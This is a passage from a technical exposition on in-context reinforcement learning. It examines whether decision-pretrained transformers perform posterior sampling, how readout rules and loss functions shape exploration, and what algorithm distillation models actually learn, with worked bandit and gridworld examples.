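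They also tested whether a model's probabilities are a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. Someone who expects to be more confident of a claim tomorrow, on average, should already be more confident today. In the two-world bandit, the probability of arm 2 starts at 0.40. A player who pulls arm 2 expects a success with probability 0.42, which would raise the figure to 0.857, and a failure with probability 0.58, which would lower it to 0.069. The average is 0.42 × 0.857 + 0.58 × 0.069 = 0.40. In general, a posterior sampler must satisfy

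E[π(a | D_{n+m}) | D_n] = π(a | D_n),

where D_n is a record of n pulls and D_{n+m} is the same record with m more. The average runs over continuations in which the rewards follow the model's own predictions.

A DPT doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. DPT' learns to predict the best arm and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in the records of a Thompson sampler. Its training therefore uses no optimal-action labels and is closer to algorithm distillation.

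### The results

The experiments used five-armed bandits with either normal noise or rewards of 0 or 1, and ten-armed linear bandits. For Sort and Replace, Chen and colleagues drew 5,000 new tasks with a record from each, changed every record, and tested whether the average change in each arm's probability was zero. For the martingale property, they generated 5,000 continuations of a single starting record and tested whether the average probabilities after the continuations matched those at the start. They repeated the tests for several record lengths, using both records collected by the model and records from another policy. The table shows how many tests rejected the hypothesis of no average change at the 5 per cent level.

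| Model | Sort and Replace: tests rejected | Martingale: tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | Not applicable |
| DPT' | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Most of the p-values are tiny. For the DPT they range from about 2 × 10⁻⁴ in a linear bandit to less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. GDPT has two exceptions, 0.099 and 0.094, both in bandits with rewards of 0 or 1.

Chen and colleagues gave the transformer in these tests learned position codes, which affect Sort because they tell the network where each pull stands in the record. Lee and colleagues left these codes out and shuffled most of their training records, because order carries no information in an ordinary bandit. Their network could still respond to order somewhat, since each position receives information only from earlier positions.

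Chen and colleagues then built a version that ignores order by removing the position codes, letting every position attend to every other, and averaging the results. Sorting a record now left the probabilities unchanged, as the design guarantees. Every Replace test still rejected, and so did every martingale test on the matching version of DPT'. Chen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to order is not the main source of the violations. That conclusion relies on Replace and on the martingale tests of DPT', and both have problems as measures of how well a network learned.

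### What the tests assume

Sort requires only that the model's implicit account of the rewards stays the same over time. A posterior sampler whose prior allowed payoffs to drift would fail Sort because it would correctly give more weight to recent rewards. But payoffs never drifted in training, so a network that had learned its training distribution would have no basis for assuming drift.

Replace requires more, because a posterior sampler can ignore the spread of an arm's rewards only if the noise level is known. If it were uncertain, rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 would suggest noisier payoffs than 0.4 and 0.6, and the sampler should become less sure of the arm's average. The new rewards in Replace have a standard deviation of about 0.58 around the arm's average, compared with 0.3 in training. A long record with that much spread would almost never occur in the training data, so a network gets almost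 no training in ignoring it, as an exact posterior sampler for the training tasks would.

Chen and colleagues reply that DPT' and GDPT meet the assumptions by construction, because both predict rewards with a normal distribution. But this restricts only the shape of the predictions, not what the network infers from the spread of past rewards.

The martingale test has a more serious problem for DPT', because even an ideal DPT' would fail it. DPT' learns rewards only from examples in which the arm it predicts is the best one. In the two-world bandit, arm 2 is the label only in world A, where it pays with probability 0.9. An ideal DPT' with an empty context would therefore draw arm 2 with probability 0.40 and, whenever it did, generate a success with probability 0.9 instead of 0.42. After one step, its average probability for arm 2 would be

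0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × (0.9 × 0.857 + 0.1 × 0.069) = 0.55,

well above the 0.40 it started with. The 80 rejections for DPT' are what its training target leads to, so they are not evidence of imperfect learning.

GDPT does not have this problem because its training records and its continuations both consist of a Thompson sampler's choices and the resulting rewards. An ideal GDPT would pass if that sampler's prior matched the tasks and the predicted reward took account of the arm drawn. Its 78 rejections are therefore better evidence, although each test covers continuations of only one starting record.

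The clearest evidence that the DPT itself does not sample exactly from the posterior is that it fails Sort. The order-blind version does not fail Sort, so the only remaining evidence against exact posterior sampling is its failures on Replace.

### How large the deviations are

A tiny p-value shows that a deviation exists, but it doesn't show that the deviation is large. The test statistic is

T² = N · z̄ᵀ S⁻¹ z̄,

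where N is the number of records, z̄ lists the average change in each arm's probability (leaving out one arm, since the changes sum to zero) and S measures how much the changes vary from record to record. For a given deviation, T² grows in proportion to N, and the p-value shrinks accordingly.

For example, the p-value for sorting records of 100 random pulls in the normal-noise bandits is 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸. With five arms and 5,000 records, this corresponds to a T² of about 505, so the average change is about 0.32 times the typical variation between records (√(505/5,000) ≈ 0.32). The p-value would be the same whether the changes varied by about 0.01 from record to record and averaged around 0.003, or varied by 0.1 and averaged around 0.03.

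The average can also hide large changes on individual records. In the five-armed bandits, the tasks and the random records treat all arms alike. A network that also treated them alike would give each arm an average probability of one fifth before and after sorting, so its average change would be zero even if sorting drastically altered its choice on every record. The rejections in these bandits therefore show that the networks favour some arms over others, and that sorting or replacing rewards changes that preference. An exact posterior sampler would show no change on any record, so the rejections count against exactness, but they don't measure how strongly a typical choice depends on order.

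Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, measures the size of the difference more directly. If a Thompson sampler chose among three arms with probabilities 0.82, 0 and 0.18, and a network used 0.80, 0.02 and 0.18, the distance would be 0.02. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between each model and Thompson sampling. On fixed records from the normal-noise bandits, the distance stayed above zero even though DPT' and GDPT chose arms about as good as Thompson sampling's. But any network with finite training would have a distance above zero, and so would an exact posterior sampler with a different prior, which their definition allows.

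The training loss also measures the deviation, because its gap above the lowest possible loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior probabilities and the network's output. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance is at most the square root of half that gap, so a gap of 0.001 would limit the distance to about 0.022. This limit applies only to records like those in training, so a network could meet it and still respond badly to sorted or replaced rewards. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) similarly proposes measuring how much predictive accuracy language models lose by not being exactly Bayesian.

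Researchers have often found small errors when they measured them in related problems. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a trained transformer with the exact Bayesian answer in a statistical estimation problem. The distance between the two was small relative to the exact method's regret.

In *Learning Source Structure* (2026), a two-layer transformer learned to predict sequences built from two independent random processes. In the test sequences, the symbols were scrambled so that the two parts were no longer independent. An exact Bayesian predictor that still assumed independence would keep making a predictable amount of error on these sequences, and after 1,024 symbols the transformer's error closely matched that amount. Agreement on a particular kind of mistake is better evidence of a shared procedure than agreement on right answers, which many methods can find when the data are easy.

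These two studies concern prediction, where the network's output does not affect the data it receives next. In *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the output does affect later data. A transformer learned to imitate Thompson sampling in a search for the highest point of an unknown function, and it did slightly worse than the exact method. The paper attributes such gaps to the network's choices leading it to data whose posterior it has not fully learned. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) addresses the same problem by adding records of the model's own actions to its training data.

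### Similar regret from different choices

If every arm's average reward lies between 0 and 1, two agents whose action probabilities differ by a total variation distance of 0.02 on a given record have expected rewards on the next pull that differ by at most 0.02. However, agents can earn similar rewards even when their action probabilities are far apart. For example, if the two best arms have average rewards of 0.70 and 0.69, an agent that always pulls the better one and an agent that splits its pulls evenly between them are at a distance of 0.5, but their regret differs by only 0.005 per round, or 2.5 over 500 rounds.

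Lee and colleagues' bandit experiment is a plainer example of different procedures producing similar regret. UCB and Thompson sampling had similar regret, although given the same record, UCB always pulls the same arm (apart from ties), while Thompson sampling relies on a random draw and may pull different ones. The DPT matched both on regret, but it can't have been following both procedures. GDPT's regret was also close to Thompson sampling's in the normal-noise bandits, where GDPT failed all of Chen and colleagues' tests.

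Equal regret therefore suggests that a trained model will collect about as much reward as posterior sampling in similar tasks, but the two may still choose actions by different procedures. Predicting which arm the model will pull when two are nearly tied, or whether reordering the same rewards will change its choice, requires examining its action probabilities in those cases.

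## What the exploration depends on, and what it lacks

A DPT's exploration depends on its loss function, its training labels, and the readout rule, which turns the model's output into an action. Changing any of these can weaken or stop the exploration, even when the network fits its training data perfectly.

### The readout rule

Lee and colleagues had the agent sample from the model's probabilities when it was building up its own record. When it had a fixed record and a single arm to choose, it took the most probable action, which makes sense because no later choice could benefit from what the agent learned from this one.

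Taking the most probable action works badly when there are later rounds. In the earlier two-world example, an agent that does this always pulls arm 1, because the probability of arm 2 stays at 0.40. In world A it loses 200 over 500 rounds. An agent that samples from the same model loses on average less than 3 in world A and less than 2 in world B over the same number of rounds.

A different deterministic rule, such as pulling arm 2 whenever its probability is above 0.3, does not solve the problem. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, show why with a very similar bandit, in which one arm is known to pay half the time and the other pays either more or less often than that. Suppose a rule uses only the current probability that the uncertain arm is better. If the rule picks the known arm when this probability has some value above zero, an agent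 that starts at that value learns nothing and picks the known arm forever. If the rule never picks the known arm, the agent keeps pulling the uncertain one even when it is worse. Either way, regret grows linearly for some starting probability. Deterministic rules can avoid this by using other information, such as how often the agent has tried each arm, which UCB also uses.

Some readout rules fall between sampling and taking the most probable action. *Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning* (Mukherjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes one that chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(v(a)/τ), where v(a) is the network's score for the action and τ is the temperature. If the scores are log-probabilities, only a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and so gives posterior sampling.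 In the two-world example, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of arm 2 from 0.40 to 0.31. A temperature of 0.1 lowers it to 0.017, so the agent would take about 59 rounds on average to try arm 2 for the first time.

Mukherjee and colleagues also train a transformer to predict each arm's reward instead of the best arm. Their basic agent pulls the arm with the highest prediction, and they warn that it may explore too little. In the two-world example, it would predict 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.42 for arm 2, so it would never try arm 2, just like the greedy player. They therefore add a version that applies a temperature of 0.05 to the predicted rewards, which would give arm 2 a probability of 0.17. But this probability depends only on the gap between the predictions. The agent would pull arm 2 just as often if the arm's average reward were already known to be 0.42 and there were nothing left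 to learn about it.

### A loss that removes exploration

When actions are numbers, such as prices, a designer may have the network output a single number and use the squared distance from the best action as the loss. Hanzhao Wang, Yu Pan and colleagues study this case in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*. For a given record, let m be the average of the best actions across the matching training examples. The average squared loss of an output q is

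(q − m)² + the variance of the best actions,

which is lowest when q = m. The ideal model therefore outputs the average best action, whereas under cross-entropy, the loss in the original DPT, it outputs a probability for each action. If the loss is the absolute distance instead, the ideal output is the median.

Averaging can stop an agent from learning anything. In one example, a seller sets a price a in each round and sees how many units sell. Average demand is 2 − a in one task and (4 − a)/5 in another, with normally distributed noise, and the two tasks are equally common. The prices that earn the most revenue are 1 and 2, so the ideal model starts at their average, 1.5. At that price, average demand is 0.5 in both tasks, so the sales don't help the model tell them apart, and it keeps charging 1.5.

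At that price, average demand is 0.5 and the sales figures have the same distribution in both tasks, so they give no evidence about which task this is. The posterior stays at one half for each task, and the model sets the price at 1.5 in every later round. The seller loses 0.25 per round in the first task and 0.05 in the second, so regret grows linearly in both.

The labels in this example would support exploration under a different loss. Suppose the model learned probabilities for the prices 1 and 2, and the seller sampled from them. At either price, average demand differs by 0.4 between the tasks. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the odds in favour of the true task would typically reach about 50 to 1 after 50 rounds.

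The example requires the average price to fall exactly where the two demand curves cross, but the same problem can occur in other cases. Wang, Pan and colleagues cite earlier pricing research, which found that sellers who only exploit past data can settle on the wrong price.

Polubarov and colleagues keep the ability to sample when actions are continuous. During training, they mix a random noise value x₀ with the best action a* to get x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·a*, where t is between 0 and 1. The network receives x_t, t and the context, and learns to predict the direction a* − x₀. This loss is also a squared error, but it applies to the direction to move from a given point. To act, the agent draws new noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. In the pricing example, an ideal model of this kind would turn half of the noise draws into a price of 1 and half into a price of 2.

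Earlier DPTs for continuous actions sampled actions from a normal distribution, and Polubarov and colleagues suspect that this limited their results. A single normal distribution fitted to the two best prices would peak at 1.5, the only price that provides no information.

### Exploration from errors

In experiments, Wang, Pan and colleagues never saw the linear regret that their theory allows, even though they did nothing to add exploration. They explain this by treating the trained network as the ideal model plus some noise. An error moves the price away from 1.5, so the sales figures start to carry information. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that regret is at most of order

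Δ_exploit · T + log k / Δ_explore,

ignoring logarithms of T. Here k is the number of possible tasks, Δ_exploit limits how much reward per round the errors cost, and Δ_explore is the least information that any of the model's actions gives for telling the true task from another.

In the pricing example, random errors of 0.1 in either direction would cost the seller 0.01 per round in the first task and 0.002 in the second. These errors would also provide very little information. At that rate, reaching odds of 50 to 1 would take more than a thousand rounds, although learning would speed up as the evidence moved the price away from 1.5.

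*OMGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on pricing, inventory and similar decisions, describes the errors that come from limited training data as an "inherent exploration mechanism". Designers can't rely on these errors for exploration, because more data or a larger network should reduce them and bring the model closer to the ideal one that never learns. It is safer to take a random action with a small fixed probability, as Wang, Pan and colleagues also suggest.

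### Greedier choices over short horizons

The models that Wang, Pan and colleagues trained explored less than standard algorithms and often earned more reward. The researchers tested four kinds of task, each for 100 rounds: bandits with 20 arms, linear bandits, pricing, and choosing how much stock to order before demand is known. The transformer had lower regret than the standard algorithms in all four. The researchers attribute this to its greedier choices and its knowledge of the training distribution, which the other algorithms lacked.

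A further experiment with only four possible bandit tasks separates these two explanations. The transformer still had lower regret than exact posterior sampling, even though posterior sampling now also used knowledge of the four tasks. Posterior sampling had more regret in the early rounds, when it was still trying poor arms.

The two-world example shows why a greedy agent can do better over a short period. After two rounds, the agent that always pulls arm 1 has an average regret of 0.32 across both worlds, while the agent that samples has 0.34. After three rounds, their average regrets are 0.48 and 0.44. Exploring adds regret at first, and two rounds are too few to make up for it.

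### From recorded contexts to the model's own

A DPT learns from contexts that another policy collected, but in deployment its own choices produce the context. As explained above, this doesn't affect the ideal model as long as the contexts satisfy compliance and have enough coverage. But a real network may be accurate only on contexts like those in its training data.

The two kinds of record can differ greatly. After 100 rounds in world B, an agent that samples from the ideal model will usually have pulled arm 2 only a few times. A policy that picked each arm with probability one half would pull arm 2 five or fewer times in about one of every 10²² such records. Lee and colleagues reduced this mismatch by varying how often the collecting policy chose each arm, but their records still did not come from the model.

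Wang, Pan and colleagues add histories that the model generates itself to the training data. For the first 50 of 130 training iterations, all the histories come from a fixed policy. After that, two thirds come from the current version of the model, acting in newly drawn tasks, and the rest come from the fixed policy. The label is always the best action for the task. The researchers generate new histories in each iteration because the model's behavior changes as it improves, and they keep some from the fixed policy because running the model is slower.

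Training a model on data that depends on its own outputs can be unstable, because each update changes the data for the next one. Wang, Pan and colleagues argue that training should be stable here if the network is flexible enough. The model's actions affect which histories appear but not the best prediction for any given history, so the same model is ideal for every batch of data.

The added histories clearly reduced regret in bandits, linear bandits and the stock-ordering task, and also helped a model with the original DPT architecture. Results were similar when the fixed policy supplied 10, 33 or 66 per cent of the histories in the later iterations, but worse at 90 per cent.

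The improvement may have come only partly from reducing the mismatch between training and deployment. The fixed policy took the best action, often with added noise, and the noise became rarer over time. By round 100, it took exactly the best action about 80 per cent of the time. This breaks compliance, and a network could reduce its training loss by copying the most common action in the record. Copying would not help in deployment, where the record contains only the model's own guesses. Model-generated histories don't contain this hint, so adding them may have helped partly by making copying less useful.

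### An action that is never the best one

Sampling from an accurate posterior can still be a poor way to explore if the most informative action is never the best one. In a version of an example by Russo and Van Roy, a bandit has ten ordinary arms. One of them, arm j, pays 1 and the others pay 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An eleventh arm pays j/100, so a payoff of 0.07 means that arm 7 is the good one.

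The eleventh arm's reward never exceeds 0.10, so it is never the best arm and posterior sampling never selects it. The agent tries the ordinary arms instead and rules out one with each failure. The good arm is equally likely to come at any position from first to tenth, so the agent pulls 4.5 wrong arms on average before finding it. An agent that starts with the eleventh arm identifies the good arm after one pull, and that pull earns 0.945 less on average than pulling the good arm would.

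The difference grows with the number of arms. With 1,000 ordinary arms, posterior sampling would waste 499.5 pulls on average, while an agent that used a similar revealing arm would still need only one. UCB would not choose the revealing arm either, because that arm's highest plausible payoff is always below that of an untried ordinary arm.

An ideal DPT would behave like the posterior sampler. The eleventh arm is never a label, so the loss minimiser gives it a probability of zero in every context, even if the training contexts contain many pulls of that arm. From those contexts, the model would learn to choose arm 7 when the eleventh arm has returned a reward of 0.07, but in a new task it would never pull the eleventh arm to get that information. Changing the temperature would leave the arm's probability at zero.

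Russo and Van Roy also give a more practical example, in which a shop shows several products at a time to a customer whose tastes it doesn't know. If the shop knew the customer's type, it would show only products of that type, so posterior sampling always shows products of a single type. If there are 20 types and customers almost always choose a product of their own type, showing five products of different types at a time would find the customer's type in at most four attempts, while posterior sampling might need 20.

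Their alternative, information-directed sampling, compares the cost of an action with what it reveals. In each round, it chooses the action probabilities that minimise

(expected regret in this round)² / (information gained about which action is best).

In the example with eleven arms, the first pull of an ordinary arm has an expected regret of 0.9 and gives 0.47 bits of information, so its ratio of squared regret to information is 1.73. The eleventh arm has an expected regret of 0.945 but gives all 3.32 bits needed to identify the good arm, so its ratio is 0.27. Information-directed sampling pulls the eleventh arm once and the good arm from then on. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) shows that a variant of the method does the same in a similar example. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) reports that information-directed sampling often does better than Thompson sampling,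 sometimes by a wide margin.

### Agents trained on total reward

Information-directed sampling looks only one round ahead. A Bayes-optimal agent chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward over all remaining rounds, taking into account how each result will change its later choices. In principle, dynamic programming can find the Bayes-optimal policy by working backwards from the last round, but Russo and Van Roy note that computing it is usually infeasible.

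In the two-world example, suppose two rounds are left and the record is empty. Pulling arm 1 twice earns 1.00 on average. Pulling arm 2 first earns an average of 0.42 in that round. If that pull succeeds, arm 2 has an expected payoff of 0.786 in the second round, and if it fails, the agent can switch to arm 1 for 0.5. The expected total is 0.42 + 0.42 × 0.786 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 1.04, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries arm 2 first, though it would pull arm 1 if only one round were left.

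This agent is deterministic, but it still explores because it accounts for the value of information and the number of rounds left. Posterior sampling ignores both, so it pulls arm 2 with probability 0.40 whether 500 rounds remain or only one.

| How the agent chooses | Average reward lost in the two-world example over 500 rounds | Average reward lost in the example with a revealing arm |
|---|---|---|
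| Most probable best action | 80 | 4.5 |
| Sampling from the posterior | about 2 | 4.5 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | about 1 | 0.945 |

The table's figures are averages over the tasks, weighted by their training proportions. The table also shows that an agent can explore without choosing randomly. In the example with a revealing arm, always taking the most probable action works as well as sampling, because each failure rules out an arm and makes the agent try another.

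Researchers can train an agent directly on total reward instead of labelling the best actions. Duan and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, RL², in 2016. A network with memory acts for many rounds in each training task, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its weights to increase total reward. After training, the weights stay fixed, as in a DPT. The network trains on records of its own actions, so it doesn't face a shift from another policy's records to its own.

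A Bayes-optimal policy minimises the loss in this kind of training, because the average total reward over many sampled tasks estimates the quantity that such a policy maximises. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) develops this account of why agents trained across many tasks come close to optimal behaviour.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea in four kinds of two-armed bandit, each lasting 20 rounds. They trained recurrent networks to maximise total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. The networks earned almost the same reward as exact Bayes-optimal agents. Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards rather than action probabilities because several different policies can be optimal in these tasks. They could also translate the internal states of one agent into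 those of the other fairly accurately.

These bandits had no revealing arm, so the experiment does not show that a network trained on total reward would learn to use one. The incentive would be strong, since over 20 rounds an agent that uses the revealing arm earns 19.055 on average, compared with 15.5 for posterior sampling. However, an untrained network gains nothing from pulling the revealing arm until it has also learned to use the result. Until then, the arm is worse than a random ordinary arm, with an average reward of 0.055 compared with 0.1, and training might discourage the network from pulling it before the network learns what the reward means.

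A DPT has the opposite problem. It can learn from recorded pulls how to interpret the revealing arm's results, but its loss doesn't reward pulling that arm. If a model gave the arm a probability of one half in the first round and halved the probabilities of the other arms, its first-round loss would rise by log 2, or about 0.69, however useful the information was.

### How predictable the exploration is

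An ideal DPT's exploration follows from the loss minimiser and the readout rule, so it is not emergent if "emergent" means that nobody could have predicted it from the training set-up. The same reasoning predicts that the agent will never pull the revealing arm.

Even a DPT that perfectly fit unlimited data would not use the revealing arm, because this limitation comes from the labels and the loss. Yang and Chen instead write that DPTs "lack exploration" because they learn only from a fixed dataset. The dataset does matter when a network learns it badly or when it covers too few situations.

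Predictions about the ideal model apply to trained networks only if they still hold when the network makes small errors. Chen and colleagues found such errors in trained DPTs when they tested for exact posterior sampling. The prediction about the revealing arm is fairly robust. A network that gave the arm a probability of 0.001 in each round would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of pulling it before finding the good arm some other way. The prediction that a seller will stay at a price of 1.5 for ever is much less robust, because any error in the price produces some evidence about the task.

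## Imitating learning histories

The labels in algorithm distillation (AD) show exploration, unlike those in DPT training, because they are the actions of agents that were still learning their tasks. A model that imitates those agents well will explore because they explored. Exploration is therefore easier to explain in an AD model than in a DPT, but AD models have also learned new tasks in fewer steps than the algorithms they imitate, which still needs explaining.

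### How algorithm distillation works

Laskin and colleagues run a reinforcement-learning algorithm, called the source, from scratch on each of many tasks. For each run, they save a learning history, which contains all the observations, actions and rewards from the first, unskilled episodes to the last, competent ones.

The transformer then learns to predict the actions in these histories. With N histories of T steps, the loss is

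−Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t),

where o_t is the observation at step t of history n, h_{t−1} is everything before it and a_t is the action the source took. Whole histories are too long for the transformer, so each training example is a window cut from a random point in a history.

The window has to cover several episodes for the source's improvement to be visible. The source's policy barely changes within one episode, so a model that saw only one could predict the next action by copying the current policy.

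In a new task, the model samples its actions and builds its own record from scratch, much as a DPT does, but it drops the oldest steps once the context window is full.

### What the models learned to do

Laskin and colleagues tested AD in five environments. A3C, the source algorithm in the grid rooms, trains one network on the experience of many parallel copies of the agent, called actors. DQN learns the value of each action.

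| Environment | What the agent has to find | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with 10 arms, 100 pulls | The arms that pay | UCB |
| Dark Room, 9 × 9 squares, 20 steps per episode | A goal that pays on every visit | A3C, 100 actors |
| Dark Room (Hard), 17 × 17 squares | A goal that pays only once | A3C, 100 actors |
| Dark Key-to-Door, 9 × 9 squares, 50 steps | An invisible key, then an invisible door | A3C, 100 actors |
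| Watermaze, a 3D maze seen as images, 50 steps | A hidden platform | DQN, 16 actors |

The training data held 2,000 histories for each grid environment and 4,000 for Watermaze. With its weights fixed, the AD model improved from episode to episode in all of them. Laskin and colleagues used RL², which trains a network directly on total reward, as an approximate upper limit. AD matched RL²'s final performance in the grid rooms and came within 13 per cent of it in Watermaze. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door in Key-to-Door appeared in training, but the model was close to optimal on combinations that were mostly new to it.

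This depended on variety in the training tasks. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 Key-to-Door tasks did not improve on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat, and the best models had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. Improvement also first appeared only when the window was about as long as one episode, and near-optimal learning needed a window of two to four episodes.

### Why expert histories are not enough

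Laskin and colleagues also trained the same transformer, with equally long windows, on the histories of agents that had already mastered their tasks, which they call expert distillation. In both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze, the model's performance stayed flat or got worse. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where the agent started each episode in a random square, sometimes near the key.

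A DPT also learns from expert actions, so the labels can't be the whole problem. The difference is that a DPT's context records another agent's behaviour, which usually includes failures, while every window in expert distillation shows an expert that goes straight to the goal and collects its reward. The model never sees a failed episode, so nothing in training determines what it should do after one. Rewards also look much the same in every window, and the expert's movements already reveal the goal, so training does little to make the model use rewards. The next section explains what goes wrong when the model reads its own movements in the same way.

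Laskin and colleagues also tested whether each model would only imitate a policy it was shown or improve on it. They filled the context window with episodes from a source agent in a new room, at a stage of training anywhere from nearly random to nearly expert, and let the model continue from there. The expert-trained model stayed at roughly the level of the policy it was given. The AD model kept improving until it was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when it started from better episodes.

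### What an ideal imitator learns

The theorem by Lin and colleagues, which extends the earlier argument about DPT to labels from any expert, shows how AD and DPT differ. Write E(a | d, M) for the probability that the expert picks action a when the record is d and the hidden task is M. The loss minimiser is then

p(a | d) = Σ_M P(M | d) · E(a | d, M).

This sum averages the expert's action probabilities over what the record leaves unknown. For a DPT, the expert always chooses the best action in M, so the sum gives posterior sampling, as shown earlier.

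In AD, the expert is the source algorithm, which doesn't know the task either and so has to choose actions from the record alone. E(a | d, M) is therefore the same for every M and can be moved outside the sum. The remaining posterior probabilities add up to 1, so p(a | d) = E(a | d), which is the source algorithm.

Lin and colleagues' bound on the reward gap between a trained model and this ideal is also much tighter for AD. The factor R, which can be enormous for a DPT trained on random records, equals 1 for AD because the algorithm that chose the labels also produced the records. The drawback is that the model inherits the source algorithm's weaknesses, and training on more histories only makes it reproduce them more exactly.

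Their experiment used LinUCB as the source. After training on 100,000 histories from ten-armed bandits, the transformer had nearly the same regret as LinUCB over 200 rounds and less regret than Thompson sampling. The theorem predicts this, since AD training doesn't favour posterior sampling over whatever the source does.

*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) nevertheless describes AD as posterior sampling. Its formula is the sum above, with the source's action probabilities as E. If the source acts on the record alone, the posterior drops out and calling AD posterior sampling adds nothing. The description is informative when the source has information missing from the model's window, as it usually did in Laskin and colleagues' experiments.

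### Where the speed-up comes from

In the grid rooms and Watermaze, the AD model needed far fewer steps in a new task than its source algorithm did. Laskin and colleagues call this gain "a byproduct of distilling a multi-stream algorithm into a single-stream one". A3C trained one network on the experience of 100 actors, but the researchers saved each actor's history separately. Each history therefore shows a policy improving from the experience of all 100 actors, but contains only a hundredth of the steps. The model learns to improve at that faster pace.

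They confirmed that the pace of the histories matters by speeding them up. They ran A3C with a single actor for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks and kept only every tenth episode. The shortened histories showed the same improvement in 200 episodes, and the model trained on them learned new tasks much faster than A3C had. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the distribution of histories "the critical design variable" in AD.

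Leaving out episodes can't create information, so the method also relies on the source algorithm not making full use of the information it collects. One visit to the key shows where it is, but A3C adjusts its weights only a little after each visit and needs many visits before it reliably goes back. A transformer with that visit in its context window could go straight to the key in the next episode. The shortened histories train it to make such large changes in behavior between episodes.

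The theorem also shows that the more the source has learned from experience outside the window, the further the ideal model moves from the source algorithm towards posterior sampling. Suppose that in the earlier two-world bandit, other actors have already found the better arm before one actor makes its first recorded pull. That pull is then arm 2 in world A and arm 1 in world B. A model with an empty window has no information about which world it is in, so it gives arm 2 a probability of 0.40, as a DPT would. The recorded actions in such data also depend on information about the task that is missing from the window, which breaks compliance.

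The comparison with the source includes only steps in the new task. The model in the single-actor experiment needed histories drawn from about four million episodes before it could learn quickly. The source agents also reached slightly higher final performance, though each had its own weights for its one task.

### A simpler rule that solves Dark Room

Learning quickly in Dark Room does not require a general learning algorithm. Its tasks differ only in the position of the goal, which stays fixed across episodes. An agent could therefore return to where a rewarded episode in its context window ended, and wander if there is no such episode. If the model does this, it has learned to revisit a square, and calling that reinforcement learning overstates the result.

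Several of the findings fit this account. The rule needs a window of about one episode, the length at which improvement first appeared. It also explains why expert histories fail, since they contain no unrewarded episodes from which a model could learn when to wander. A version of the rule with two stops would be enough for Key-to-Door. Watermaze is harder to navigate because the agent sees only images, but it also has a single hidden place that stays fixed.

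The simple rule and a sophisticated learner are hard to tell apart in Dark Room because they agree once the goal is found. After receiving a reward on a square, an exact Bayesian agent assigns probability 1 to the goal being there and walks back to it in the next episode. The two differ before the first reward, when a good learner would avoid squares it had already searched and the simple rule would wander over them again.

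A clearer test would change the task so that the rule fails. For example, the room could have two goals, one that gives a reward on 80 per cent of visits and one that gives the same reward on 30 per cent. An agent that follows the rule and finds the worse goal first will return to it forever, because its last reward always came from there. An agent that runs a general learning algorithm would keep exploring a little, compare the average rewards and switch to the better goal. If a model trained only on ordinary Dark Room tasks switched, that would be strong evidence that it had learned more than the rule. The theorem predicts neither result, because no training history contains two goals.

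One reply to the objection is Laskin and colleagues' bandit experiment. In training, the rewards were usually under the odd-numbered arms (95 per cent of the time), and in the test they were usually under the even-numbered ones. AD did nearly as well as UCB after the change, while RL² did well only on bandits like those in training. A model that had memorised where the rewards usually were would have failed. But a crude habit of staying with an arm that gave a reward would also have worked after the change, so the test does not show that the model had learned UCB's way of exploring. Lin and colleagues report that in their early experiments trained transformers did not generalise well to shifted rewards or longer runs.

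Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, changed the controls instead. In some training histories, the agent's moves had different effects, such as going in the opposite direction, but each history used only one set of controls. The test room used one set in one half and the other set in the other. A general learner could work out from its own moves which controls applied where. AD and the other methods they tested all did worse in the divided room than in ordinary ones. So the models had learned to handle either set of controls, but had trouble when one room required both.

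Evidence about the mechanism comes from *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024), which built a lookup operation into the transformer. At each step, the lookup finds earlier points in the window where the same short sequence of states occurred and passes on what came next. In Key-to-Door, the modified model came close to optimal performance with 100 training goals and up to 27 times less data than ordinary AD needs. With so little data, ordinary AD levelled off well below that performance. In one Dark Room comparison, a random search over training settings found a good model after about 20 attempts with the lookup and more than 400 without it.

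The simple rule mostly requires lookup, so these results make it more likely that AD models rely on something like it in grid rooms. They aren't conclusive, because a more general learner would also need to look up what happened the last time it was in a given state.

The generality of the learner AD produces probably depends on what its training tasks require. In a bandit where every pull returns a noisy payoff, an agent has to average each arm's payoffs, because returning to the arm that gave the last reward is useless. AD models trained on such bandits do about as well as UCB on new bandits.

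### Remembering beyond the window

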